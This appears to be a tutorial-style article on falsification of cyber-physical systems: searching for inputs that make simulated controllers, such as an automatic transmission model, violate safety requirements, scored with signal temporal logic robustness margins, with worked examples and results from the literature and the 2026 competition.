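# Heuristic search for inputs that push a system's output past a safety limit

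## Searching for the input that breaks a safety limit

Falsification means testing a system by searching for an input that makes it violate a safety requirement. Control engineers use it on engines, aircraft controllers and vehicles, mostly in simulation. They run the system on one input, measure how close the output came to the limit, and use that measurement to choose the next input. Software engineers independently developed much the same method, which they call search-based testing.

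The system under test may be a program, a controller, or a simulated machine that includes its controller. In each run, it receives an input signal, which is the full sequence of values that go in, and produces an output trace, which is the full sequence of values that come out. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through a standard example, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The input signal is the throttle and brake positions over 50 seconds, and the output trace records the car's speed, the engine speed and the gear. One requirement sets a safety limit of 120 on the car's speed during the first 20 seconds.

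If the driver holds full throttle and eases off shortly before the 20 seconds are up, the speed inside the window peaks at 119.6 and the car passes. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and fails. A bare verdict of pass or fail would put the first of these runs in the same class as a car that never moved. Testers therefore compute a margin for each run, a signed number that is positive if the requirement holds, negative if the run violates it, and near zero at the limit. The two runs have margins of about 0.4 and -0.2. (The literature calls this number "robustness".)

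Nobody can try every input. The throttle can take any value at any moment, so the space of possible input signals has infinitely many dimensions, as Dang notes in *Semi-formal Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Simplifying the signals can still leave too many to test. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe each throttle-and-brake input with only ten numbers, but trying ten settings for each number would take ten billion runs, or more than 300 years at one second per run.

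### The loop

Falsification replaces the exhaustive list with a loop of five steps:

1. Propose an input signal within the allowed range.
2. Run the system on it and record the output trace.
3. Score the trace by computing its margin.
4. Stop if the margin is negative. The input is then a counterexample, an input that violates the requirement.
5. Otherwise propose another input in the light of the scores so far, and go back to step 2.

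The loop also ends when it reaches the simulation budget, the largest number of runs the tester will allow. S-TaLiRo, one of the first public tools for this kind of search, then returns the trace with the smallest margin it found. In *S-TaLiRo*, Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues suggest that such a near miss can help a developer understand why a requirement holds or redirect a failed search.

The five steps form a black-box method, which uses only the system's inputs and outputs, so the same loop can test a diagram of an engine, a compiled program or a neural network. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, count a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. By that definition, a very large neural network is a black box even when the tester has all its weights.

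Most of the difficulty is in step 5. Many of the search algorithms used there make random choices, so two searches on the same system can end differently, and a failed search may have missed an unsafe input by chance. The share of searches that succeed is called the falsification rate. For its experiments, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) deliberately uses requirements on which its baseline search had a falsification rate between 55% and 90%.

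### A system small enough to work by hand

Take a system whose output x starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the current input at each step:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5u(t)

The system runs for four steps, with inputs u(0) to u(3) each between 0 and 1. The value of x must stay at or below 0.9. The margin of a run is 0.9 minus the highest value x reaches.

Suppose the tester begins with a constant input of 0.5 and then raises one input at a time to 1, starting from the last.

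| Inputs u(0) to u(3) | Outputs x(1) to x(4) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375, 0.46875 | 0.43125 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375, 0.71875 | 0.18125 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.375, 0.6875, 0.84375 | 0.05625 |
| 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.625, 0.8125, 0.90625 | -0.00625 |

The fourth run is a counterexample. The first three runs all pass, and a tester who knew only that would have had no reason to prefer the third input to the first. The falling margin shows that the third came closer to the limit. A constant input of 1 goes further over the limit than the fourth run. The output climbs through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 to a peak of 0.9375, which gives a margin of -0.0375, the lowest possible for this system.

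This example is easy to search because raising any input always raises the output, so every step in the right direction improves the score. In a car that changes gear, more throttle at one moment can lead to a different gear and a lower engine speed a moment later, so the score can worsen before it improves.

### Proof and random testing

Formal verification has the opposite aim: to prove that no violating input exists. On the four-step system a proof takes a few lines. Unrolling the rule gives

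x(4) = 0.0625u(0) + 0.125u(1) + 0.25u(2) + 0.5u(3)

and the four weights add up to 0.9375. Suppose a designer repairs the system by capping every input at 0.95. Then x(4) can never exceed 0.95 × 0.9375 = 0.890625, the earlier outputs have lower ceilings still, and the system is safe for all of its infinitely many inputs. No number of test runs could establish as much.

The proof was easy because the rule was known and simple. Engineers often model real control systems as hybrid automata, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches such as gear changes. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) explain in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that verifying these models is undecidable in general, even for simple safety requirements, so no algorithm can be sure to finish with the right answer in every case. In practice, even a small model can be too hard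 to verify. An earlier version of the transmission model had only 69 blocks and two continuous state variables, but its look-up tables and switching conditions put it beyond the best verification tools of the time. Corso and colleagues say formal verification is difficult in general because it has to consider every possible execution.

Falsification cannot prove that a system is safe, but it works on almost any system that can be run. A counterexample shows that the simulated system violates the requirement, and anyone can check it by running the input again. The real machine may not have the same fault, however, as two cases that McMinn (2004) recounts in *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* show. In a test of an engine controller, the search triggered a variety of error conditions, but with combinations of inputs that could not occur in actual operation. In a test of an automated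 parking system, some of the collisions occurred because the simulator calculated the car's position too imprecisely. Testers therefore have to set the allowed range of inputs carefully and examine each counterexample before attributing the fault to the controller.

Abbas and colleagues recommend running the search even on systems that have passed verification, because a run that stays within the limit by only a small margin points to a design with little room for error. A proof that the system stays within the limit would not reveal this.

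Random testing is the cheaper rival. It draws each input without regard to earlier results, and how well it does depends on how rare the failures are. In the four-step system the violating inputs fill a small corner of the input space near (1, 1, 1, 1). The corner's volume is

0.0375⁴ / (24 × 0.0625 × 0.125 × 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.000084

so the failing fraction, the share of the input space that violates the requirement, is about one part in 12,000. A tester who draws all four inputs uniformly at random, with a budget of 1,000 runs, has roughly an 8% chance of seeing a violation. The search in the table needed four runs.

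On real systems, guided search sometimes does much better than random testing and sometimes only slightly better. Abbas and colleagues found that a search guided by the margin could often falsify requirements that uniform random sampling could not easily falsify. But McMinn describes a study in which Nigel Tracey planted faults in a nuclear plant's protection software, about 2,000 lines of code, to see which methods would catch them. Two guided searches caught all of the roughly 170 faults that changed the program's behaviour, while random testing and simple hill climbing caught over 90%. Where faults are plentiful or easy to trigger, guidance adds little, so random testing is sensible to try first.

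### Where the method came from

The software branch is older. Cohen's *The Maturation of Search-Based Software Testing* dates it to a 1976 paper by Webb Miller and David Spooner on generating test data, and notes that about a decade passed before Bogdan Korel took up the idea again. Later work used metaheuristics, general-purpose search strategies such as simulated annealing and genetic algorithms, which need only a way to score candidate solutions. The motive, according to McMinn's survey, is that trying every input of a reasonably sized program is infeasible and random inputs are unlikely to exercise its deeper features.

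In an early example of testing controllers this way, *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms* (Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong, 1993) used a genetic algorithm to look for combinations of faults that would provoke noteworthy behaviour in the controller of a simulated autonomous vehicle. By the late 1990s DaimlerChrysler was applying search to automotive software, and the parking test with the imprecise simulator belongs to this line of work. In that test, Oliver Buehler and Joachim Wegener described each scenario by the dimensions of the parking space and the starting position of the car, and scored it by the smallest distance between the car and the collision area. Out of about 900 simulated scenarios, more than 25 ended in a collision. These collisions exposed the simulator's fault and also a real weakness in the controller, which had trouble when the space was some way off and the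 car started close to an obstacle on one side.

Distance to a collision is an obvious score for a parking system, but many requirements have no obvious score, especially those with conditions and deadlines. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, consider the rule that a signal which drops below -10 must rise above 10 within two time units. They show two signals that obey it, one comfortably and one so narrowly that a little noise would make it break the rule. They therefore define a margin for any requirement written in metric temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and by when. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, develop related measures of distance in both time and value, and propose using them to guide simulation. Their work helped establish signal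 temporal logic (STL), the language in which most falsification benchmarks now state their requirements.

Once control engineers could compute a margin for almost any timed requirement, they could use a general-purpose optimiser for the search. Alexandre Donzé published the toolbox Breach in 2010, and S-TaLiRo followed in 2011. According to Annapureddy and colleagues, Breach could then compute margins but could not yet falsify arbitrary models in Simulink, the graphical environment that much of the car and aircraft industry uses to design control software. S-TaLiRo could falsify such models. It was demonstrated on a heating system with only four heaters for ten rooms, in which no room was to fall below its own minimum temperature. The tool varied the starting temperatures and the input signal, and found a run with a margin of -0.429.

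Later work has mostly changed how the search chooses the next input. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a large language model to choose it, but their loop still runs a simulator, computes the margin to the safety limit, and stops when that margin turns negative.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the chance of failure

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that involve searching for failures. Falsification in the strict sense means finding any input that violates the requirement, however odd. It requires no assumptions about which inputs are common, so it is useful for finding faults that nobody had thought of. It can also return a scenario so far-fetched that engineers dismiss it.

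Most-likely-failure analysis adds a probability model of the inputs, built from data or expert judgment, and finds the most probable input that violates the limit. This can differ considerably from the input that causes the most severe failure. In the four-step system, suppose each input independently follows the same bell curve, centered at 0.5 and cut off at 0 and 1. The most severe violation is at (1, 1, 1, 1), but the most likely one is just past (0.68, 0.86, 1, 1). The early inputs have little effect on the final output, so raising them all the way to 1 would make the combination much less probable while barely changing the output.

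Estimating the probability of failure differs from searching for a single failure because it produces a number for the whole system, and one counterexample contributes very little to that number. The estimate matters most for systems that no designer can make perfectly safe, where a regulator has to decide whether failures are rare enough to accept. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues work on this problem for systems such as self-driving cars, where dangerous events are so rare that measuring their rate on real roads would be too expensive.

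The raw results of a falsification search cannot be used as such an estimate, because the tester chooses runs that lead towards the limit. One of the four runs in the table violated the limit, yet the true probability of a violation is about 1 in 12,000 if all inputs are equally likely. Importance sampling can correct for this kind of bias. It draws inputs from a distribution that favours failures, then weights each failure by p/q, where p is the input's probability density in normal operation and q is its density under the sampling distribution. This requires knowing q, which an ordinary falsification search does not usually provide, since it picks each input based on the last few scores.

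## Scoring how close an output comes to the limit

A search guided only by pass or fail does no better than random testing until it finds the first violation, so testers need a good measure of the margin, which is how far an output is from its limit. For a cap on one output, the margin is the cap minus the output. Many requirements also contain conditions, deadlines and combinations of signals, which engineers write in signal temporal logic (STL). STL has a small set of operators, each with a rule for computing the margin of the whole expression from the margins of its parts.

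### From a requirement to a number

| Expression | What it requires | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Simple condition, such as speed < 120 | The condition holds at this moment | Distance to the threshold: 120 − speed |
| not A | A does not hold | Margin of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | Both hold | The smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | At least one holds | The larger of the two margins |
| if A then B | Either A does not hold or B does | The larger of B's margin and A's margin with its sign changed |
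| always A | A holds at every moment in a time window | The minimum of A's margin over the window |
| eventually A | A holds at some moment in the window | The maximum of A's margin over the window |
| A until B | B holds at some moment in the window, and A holds up to then | For each moment, the smaller of B's margin there and A's lowest margin so far; then the largest of these |

Each window starts when its operator applies, so engineers can nest operators. However deep the nesting, the sign of the margin correctly shows whether the output meets the requirement, unless the margin is exactly zero.

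A rule from Fainekos and Pappas can be written in STL as "always, if x < −10, then eventually, within two time units, x > 10", where x is the signal. At each moment, the margin is the larger of x + 10 and the highest value of x − 10 over the next two time units. Because the rule must hold at every moment, the signal's score is the lowest of these margins.

Suppose x has the values 0, -12, -3, 9 and 12 at times 0 to 4, and the rule applies from time 0 to time 2. The margins at those three times are 10, -1 and 7, so the run violates the rule with a margin of -1. The violation occurs at time 1, when x is -12, because x reaches only 9 by time 3 instead of rising above 10. The run would have satisfied the rule if x had been just over 1 higher at time 3, or 2 higher at time 1. The rule for "or" takes the larger margin, so it measures the smaller of these two changes.

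The margin in this example depends only on the height of the signal. The signal recovered to 12 one time unit late, but the margin would still have been -1 if the signal had stayed at 9.

### The speed limit worked through

Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list the requirements that falsification tools face in an annual competition. The first, AT1, is the speed limit on the car with the automatic transmission: always, from 0 to 20 seconds, speed at most 120. (The competition's own formula says "below 120", which makes no difference to the margin.)

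At each moment t the simple condition has the margin 120 − speed(t). The "always" takes the minimum over the window, and that minimum occurs where the speed is highest. The margin of the run is therefore

120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds)

The margin is about +0.4 for the near miss at 119.6 and -0.2 for the violation at 120.2. In the near miss that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe, the driver holds full throttle for about 16.7 seconds, then eases off, and never brakes. The car passes 120 just after the 20-second window ends, so AT1 does not count it. In both runs, the highest speed in the window comes at its end, so the speed at that instant determines the score and the remaining 30 seconds of the simulation do not affect it.

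### Plants with many sensors

A water-treatment plant has dozens of sensors and actuators, and many of its sensors have both a lower and an upper safety threshold. Chen, Poskitt and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences*, define a score for any group of such sensors. For a sensor with thresholds L and H, let r be the width of the safe range, H − L, and let d be the distance from the reading to the nearer threshold. The sensor contributes

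1 / (d/r)

and the score is the sum over all sensors in the group. Unlike a margin, this score rises as the plant approaches danger, so the search maximises it. A sensor in the middle of its range contributes 2, the lowest possible amount, and the contribution grows without bound as the reading nears a threshold.

Dividing by the width of the range matters when sensors use different units. Suppose a tank's level must stay between 200 and 1,000 millimetres and is at 900, while a pressure must stay between 10 and 30 and is at 20. The tank contributes 8 to the score and the pressure 2, so most of the score comes from the tank, which is near its limit. The STL margin for the same requirement is the smallest distance to any threshold, which here is the pressure's distance of 10, even though the pressure is midway between its limits.

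Chen and colleagues nevertheless had little success with combined scores on their two water systems. Some sensors, such as the flow meters in the first stage of the treatment plant, were easy to push out of range, and they dominated the attacks the search found. The team therefore scored one sensor at a time. They used the reading itself as the score to push it too high, and its negative to push it too low. Treating the two directions as separate targets also produced a wider variety of attacks.

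One goal, cutting off the water to one of six customers without disturbing the other five, required readings from several sensors. Chen and colleagues scored it by multiplying the reciprocal of the target's flow by the flows of the other five. The score rises as the target's flow drops, and falls if any other customer's flow drops.

### When one signal hides another

The rules for "and" and "or" compare margins directly, even when one is measured in engine revolutions and the other in kilometres per hour. Researchers call this the scale problem. It affects many requirements, since the rule for "if" is a form of "or" and most requirements in industry have the form "always, if a trigger occurs, then a countermeasure holds", as Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini note in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019).

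Their example is a car whose road speed must be above 20 whenever its engine speed is above 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment the margin is

the larger of (4,000 − engine speed) and (road speed − 20)

and the margin of the run is the lowest of these values. A violation needs a fast engine in a slow car. Now take two runs that both reach 3,900 revolutions at their peak, the first at a road speed of 60 and the second at 22. The first compares 100 with 40, and the second compares 100 with 2. Both runs score 100, although the second is far closer to a violation. Road speed starts to affect the score only when the engine is within a few dozen revolutions of 4,000. In revolutions per hour the shortfall of 100 becomes 6,000, and the engine has to come even closer to its threshold before road speed matters.

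*Hierarchical Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, 2020) shows that rescaling the signals to similar sizes, an obvious fix, can make the search worse. His test required speed to stay below 135 and engine speed below 4,780. He multiplied the speed and its limit by various factors and, for each factor, ran 30 searches with the toolbox Breach, which uses the standard margin. He also tried a "bandit" method, explained below.

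| Speed multiplied by | Successful searches with the standard margin | Successful searches with the bandit method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| 1 | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 10 | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| 1,000 | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Engine speeds run to thousands and road speeds only to a hundred or so, so putting them on a common scale means multiplying the road speed by 10 or more. With that scaling, the standard search never succeeded, because the engine in this system easily gets close to 4,780 revolutions but cannot exceed it. A run that peaks at 4,700 revolutions and a road speed of 50 has margins of 80 and 85, and the "and" takes the smaller one, 80, as the score. The search then favors inputs that raise the engine speed, even though it cannot cross its limit. Multiplying the road speed by 10 raises its margin to 850 and makes the engine even more likely to determine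 the score. Dividing it by 100 lowers the margin to 0.85, so the road speed determines the score and the search makes progress. The right factor depends on what the system can do, which the tester does not know beforehand.

The bandit method is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find out which of several slot machines pays best by playing them. Here the machines are the two parts of the requirement. In each round the method picks one part and tries to lower that part's margin. It rates each part by the fraction of its initial margin that the search has removed so far, so it doesn't need to compare the two margins themselves. If the engine's margin has fallen from 1,000 to 900 and the speed's from 40 to 20, their ratings are 0.1 and 0.5. The units cancel out, which is why the last column of the table barely changes.

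ForeSee, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, extends this idea to requirements with many nested parts. Its score mixes numbers with plain true-or-false verdicts. ForeSee picks one simple condition to measure numerically and only checks whether each of the others is true or false. The rules for combining them are short:

- In "A or B", with A chosen, a moment at which B is true gets a score of plus infinity, because the requirement holds there whatever A does. If B is false, the score is A's margin.
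- In "A and B", with A chosen, a moment at which B is false gets minus infinity, because that already violates the requirement. If B is true, the score is A's margin.

Whichever condition ForeSee picks, the sign of the score still correctly shows whether the run violated the requirement. In the example with the 4,000-revolution threshold, if ForeSee picks the engine condition, the minimum excludes every moment when the car moves faster than 20. The score is then 4,000 minus the highest engine speed while the car is slow. If that speed was 2,500 revolutions in the first run and 3,700 in the second, the scores are 1,500 and 300. The standard margin was 100 for both runs, but this score correctly ranks the second as closer to a violation.

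The method depends on choosing a good condition, which ForeSee does by a tree search over the structure of the requirement. If a violation needs several conditions to fail together and each is hard to break, no choice helps much, and comparing the choices wastes time. The bandit method has a similar weakness. For an "or", it measures one part only at moments when the other part is already false, so it makes no progress if such moments are very rare.

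Masking can also arise when testers restrict the inputs. A driver would not normally press the throttle and brake together, so a counterexample that does so may be worthless. Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo (2020), in *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification*, tried three ways to build such a rule into the score. The simplest rewrites the requirement as "if the input obeys the rule, then the output is safe". An input that breaks the rule then always gets a positive score, so it never counts as a counterexample. But scoring the "if" again means comparing two unlike quantities. The second method gives the rule strict priority over the safety margin. If an input breaks the rule, the size of the breach dominates its score, and the safety margin counts only for inputs that obey the rule. The third method keeps this priority and also skips the simulation for inputs that break the rule.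 In tests on three models and 17 requirements, no method was always best, though the two with strict priority did somewhat better on average.

### Flat stretches in the score

Some outputs, such as a car's gear, have only a few possible values. One of the competition's requirements, AT51, is that whenever the car shifts into first gear during the first 30 seconds, it must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. The car is either in first gear or not, so a run that holds the gear for 2.6 seconds gets the same score as one that holds it for 20, although a slightly different throttle might have broken the requirement in the 2.6-second case.

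The search is then on a plateau, a region where small changes to the input leave the score unchanged, so the margin gives it no more guidance than a pass/fail verdict would.

Discrete outputs can also keep the score from reflecting changes in a continuous signal. Suppose a tester requires a car with four gears to stay below gear 5 and below a speed of 120. The gear condition can never fail, and in fourth gear its margin is 1. Since "and" takes the smaller margin, every run that reaches fourth gear and stays below 119 scores 1, and raising the speed from 60 to 118 does not improve the score. ForeSee's score solves this problem because it can measure the speed and treat the gear condition as simply true. It does not help with AT51, where every condition concerns the gear.

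For requirements about duration or deadlines, it is better to measure distance in time, as in Donzé and Maler's work. For AT51, a tester could score the time spent in first gear minus the required 2.5 seconds. The two runs above would then have margins of 0.1 and 17.5 seconds, and the search could gradually shorten the time in first gear.

*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) adds timing to the logic itself through averaged versions of the time operators. The ordinary "eventually" takes the highest margin in the window, regardless of when it occurs. The averaged version takes the highest margin reached so far at each moment and averages these values over the window, counting zero until the condition first holds. For example, if a signal must exceed a threshold within 10 seconds and jumps to 5 above it, the ordinary score is 5 whether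 the jump comes after 2 seconds or after 9. The averaged score is 4 for the early jump and 0.5 for the late one. Because the averaged score falls as the jump gets later, it can guide a search toward a missed deadline.

### A score set by a single instant

Taking the minimum or maximum discards most of the output trace. A car that reaches a speed of 119 only once has the same AT1 margin, 1, as a car that holds 119 for ten seconds. The moment that determines the margin can also jump from one part of the run to another as the search changes the input, which puts a sharp corner in the score.

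Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call that instant the critical time. They keep the standard margin but also give the language model that proposes inputs the critical time and the output values at that moment. They found that this improved the search. Conventional optimisers work from numbers alone and cannot use this extra information, so other researchers have changed the score.

Smooth margins replace the minimum and maximum with formulas to which every moment contributes. Proposals include versions built on arithmetic and geometric means and versions that accumulate the margin over time. A common smooth substitute for the minimum of the margins m₁ to mₙ is

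−(1/k) × ln(e^(−k·m₁) + … + e^(−k·mₙ))

where k sets how closely the formula follows the true minimum. Take a run with margins of 1, 10 and 10 at three moments, and another with margins of 1, 1 and 1. The true minimum is 1 for both. With k = 1, the smooth score is almost exactly 1 for the first run and about -0.1 for the second, so the search prefers the run that stays close to the limit.

However, the second score is negative even though the run never crossed the limit. The formula can fall below the true minimum by as much as ln(n)/k. The competition records the car's outputs every 0.01 seconds, so n is 2,001 for AT1's window and ln(n) is about 7.6. Even with k = 10, the smooth score could be too low by 0.76, which is more than the margin of the near miss. A larger k reduces the error but brings back the sharp corners. Testers who guide the search with a smooth score should therefore still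 use the exact margin to decide whether a run is a counterexample. Smooth scores also have derivatives, which matter for gradient-based methods.

### Scores written by hand

An engineer who knows the system may have a good idea of which inputs will cause trouble. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, present ATheNA, a tool that lets the engineer put this knowledge into the score. It combines two numbers:

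f = p × (automatic score) + (1 − p) × (hand-written score)

The automatic score is the margin from the requirement. The weight p lies between 0 and 1, and the search tries to minimize f. For a limit on the car's speed, Formica and colleagues suggest using the average brake value minus the average throttle value as the hand-written score. Lowering this score means more throttle and less brake, which makes the car go faster.

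A hand-written score gives the search some direction even where the margin is flat. But blending it with the margin creates its own scale problem. In the near miss on AT1, the throttle averages about 41.7 over the 50 seconds and the brake is zero, so the hand-written score is -41.7, while the margin is only 0.42. If a tester combined these raw numbers with equal weights, f would be about -20.6. The margin would hardly affect the search, and the tester could mistake the negative value for a violation. As with smooth scores, the tester has to use the exact margin to decide whether the limit was violated.

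In their main experiment, Formica and colleagues compared ATheNA with S-TaLiRo, which uses only the automatic score, and with a version of ATheNA that uses only the hand-written score. They tested 39 combinations of requirements and allowed inputs, with two ways of blending the scores. Depending on the blend, ATheNA produced 7.9% or 11.9% more failure-revealing tests than S-TaLiRo, and 8.1% or 12.1% more than the hand-written score alone. It also found a violation in each of two larger models, an electrical control system for a car and a mechanical ventilator. The gains are modest, but they suggest that each score contains useful information missing from the other.

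The main objection to hand-written scores is that the engineer may need to know where the fault lies before writing a useful one. Formica and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are biased and can keep the search in regions that contain no failures. The opposite danger is that a score already describes the failing input. For the 2026 competition, the ATheNA team wrote a score for each requirement by reverse-engineering the model. For AT51, the requirement about first gear, the score rewards heavy braking and throttle settings close to 35%, 0% and 50% at the first three points of the input signal. The automatic score has zero weight for this requirement and the matching one about fourth gear, so in both cases the search ignores the margin and steers towards a pattern the team had worked out from the model.

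Khandait and colleagues report a competition rule that where tools may choose how to encode their inputs, the encoding must follow from the problem and must not add knowledge about the solutions. The rule covers only encodings, but a score based on the throttle settings adds the same kind of knowledge. A success on AT51 is therefore weak evidence of how ATheNA would do on an unfamiliar system. This matters much less to an engineer testing a real product, since a counterexample is just as valid if a good guess led to it. The risk in practice is that the engineer guesses wrong, and keeping some weight on the automatic score gives the search a chance to find faults that nobody suspected.

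## Encoding an input and choosing the next one

Besides a margin, a search needs a way to vary the input. An input signal can change at any instant, so testers describe each signal by a short list of numbers and search over these lists. The encoding can matter as much as the method for picking the next list.

### From a signal to a list of numbers

The usual encoding fixes a few moments in the run, called control points, and the search chooses the signal's value at each one. Interpolation gives the values in between. *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramezani, 2022) uses seven evenly spaced control points for the throttle and three for the brake on a variant of the transmission model. With the same encoding, AT1 (the speed limit of 120 over 20 seconds) becomes a search over ten numbers: seven throttle values between 0 and 100 and three brake values between 0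 and 325.

In a 50-second run, the seven throttle points fall at 0, 8.3, 16.7, 25, 33.3, 41.7 and 50 seconds. The near miss on AT1 is encoded as 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 for the throttle and 0, 0, 0 for the brake. The violation has 100 for all seven throttle values. If straight lines join the points, the last three throttle values and the last brake value shape the signals only after 25 seconds, so they cannot affect AT1. The search therefore wastes a run when it changes only these four of the ten numbers.

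Interpolation also determines which signals are possible. The simplest rule holds each value until the next control point, which produces steps. Linear interpolation produces ramps. Pchip, also common, draws a smooth curve that never overshoots the values it connects. (An ordinary spline can overshoot, so it may produce a throttle value above 100%.) A repeating signal can be encoded with fewer numbers as a pulse. Ramezani describes a pulse by its period, base, amplitude, delay and width. These five numbers can switch a signal on and off many times in a run, whereas a step encoding needs a separate value for every switch.

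More control points allow more kinds of signal but also enlarge the search space. Results for three requirements, AT6a, AT6b and AT6c, show the effect. Each caps the car's speed if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. An input that breaks one must make the car go fast while keeping the engine slow, so a single hard push on the throttle can spoil the attempt. In *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Line-Search Falsification Method*, Ramezani, Claessen and colleagues (2022) gave each pedal 20 step values, and random testing never broke any of the three within 1,000 runs. In the 2026 competition's version with step-shaped inputs, the pedals could change at most every five seconds, which leaves about seven values per pedal, and random testing broke all three in every search.

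The number of values is probably the main reason. If each random throttle value had a 60% chance of being gentle enough, all of them would be gentle enough about once in 36 tries with seven values, and about once in 27,000 with 20.

### The same requirement under two encodings

AT51, the requirement that the car stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, shows how much the encoding can matter. The competition that Khandait and colleagues report has two sets of input rules. Under the free-form rules, each team chooses its own encoding and may use curves, ramps or steps, while the other rules allow only steps. The organisers also ran uniform random testing under both sets of rules as a baseline.

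With free-form signals, random testing broke AT51 in only one of ten searches, on its 923rd run. With step-shaped signals, it succeeded in all ten, after 20.5 runs on average. The free-form encoding can also produce the step-shaped counterexamples, but it does so much less often.

Khandait and colleagues report that Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, used smooth pchip curves under the free-form rules and steps under the others. Its main search method never broke AT51 with the curves, but with steps it broke it in all ten searches, after 10.1 runs on average. ForeSee used steps under both sets of rules and always broke it. The curves probably failed because the car leaves first gear within 2.5 seconds only if the pedals change abruptly, and a smooth curve through widely spaced points changes too gradually. The paper does not say how the random tester interpolated its free-form signals.

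Steps do worse on some requirements. On AT52, which is the same requirement for second gear, random testing needed 4.1 runs on average with free-form signals and 74.1 with steps. A tester cannot know beforehand which encoding suits a requirement, and a search will never find a fault if its encoding cannot express an input that triggers it. After a failed search, it therefore makes sense to try another encoding before doing more runs with the old one.

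### Adding control points during the search

Evenly spaced points work badly when the timing of a change matters. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi, 2017) gives the example of a system that returns its input over one second. The only signals that violate its requirement stay below 0.2 until time 0.51 and are above 0.8 from time 0.55 on. A step signal therefore has to change within a 0.04-second gap. If the steps are equal, the signal needs eleven of them before a boundary falls in the gap, at 6/11 ≈ 0.545. (The paper gives nine, but no boundary between nine equal steps falls there.) If the search can also choose when the step happens, three numbers are enough: a low value, a high value, and the time of the change.

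One method starts with constant signals, the simplest possible, and searches those for a counterexample. If it finds none, it adds a control point to one of the inputs and searches again. Each new point adds two numbers, a value and a time. The search can place its points close together in a short interval where the signal has to change quickly and keep the signal nearly flat for the rest of the run.

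In *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues also start with coarse signals, but they restrict both times and values to a grid and refine the grid whenever a search fails. One way to refine it is to halve every spacing, but the number of possible signals quickly becomes too large to search. A signal with four control points and five possible values at each has 5⁴ = 625 versions. After one halving, it has seven points and nine possible values at each, which makes 9⁷, or almost 4.8 million versions. The number grows more slowly if the tool adds only one time or one value per round. For example, it can put a new control point in the middle of the largest gap, so points at 0, 1.1, 5.3, 7.3 and 10 seconds gain one at 3.2. For values, it can split the largest gap in the same way or add a new level at random.

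One test of the refining tool used a detector that reacts if its input falls at a certain rate between 5 and 7 seconds into the run. S-TaLiRo, with a fixed encoding, failed to find the fault in 2,000 runs with two control points and failed again with four. With eight, it needed only 17 runs. The refining tool started with two to four points and found the fault after 206 to 575 runs, depending on the set-up. In one of these searches, the margin stopped improving from the fourth refinement to the seventh, but the search later found the fault. A tester who already knew the right number of points would do much better with a fixed encoding, but few testers know the system that well at the start.

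### Keeping the inputs realistic

Keeping each signal within its range does not by itself make an input realistic. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 searches for a violation of a speed limit like AT1, but over 30 seconds instead of 20, with no rule about pressing the throttle and brake together. All 30 searches succeeded, but 29 of the counterexamples had both pedals pressed at once at some point.

With the setting they used in their main experiments, the score that gives such a rule strict priority is

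10 × ⌈9b⌉ + 9m

where b is the size of the breach as a share of the largest breach expected, m is the safety margin as a share of the largest margin expected (zero if the run violates the requirement), and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. An input that obeys the rule has b = 0 and scores at most 9. Any breach, however small, adds at least 10.

Breaches of 0.45 and 0.55 both round up to 5, so the score does not reward a smaller breach within any of the nine levels. This may partly explain why strict priority did badly on the two-pedal rule, which requires at least one pedal to be at exactly zero throughout. Rewriting the requirement with an "if" succeeded in 18 of 30 searches, while strict priority succeeded in two, and in none when it also skipped simulations of inputs that broke the rule. Under another rule, that a throttle above 70 must be below 10 six seconds later, the three methods succeeded 13,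 14 and 19 times respectively.

Some rules need no penalty because the tester can build them into the encoding. For example, if a single signal from -325 to 100 represents both pedals, with negative values for the brake and positive values for the throttle, the input can never apply both at once. This encoding also needs fewer control points than two separate signals. Rules that link distant moments are harder to build in, so a penalty is often more practical for them.

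### A hill climb by hand

Once the input is a list of numbers, the search needs a rule for choosing the next list. Hill climbing keeps a single input, tries small changes to it, and moves to the best of them if the score improves. (In falsification a lower margin is better, so the search actually goes downhill.)

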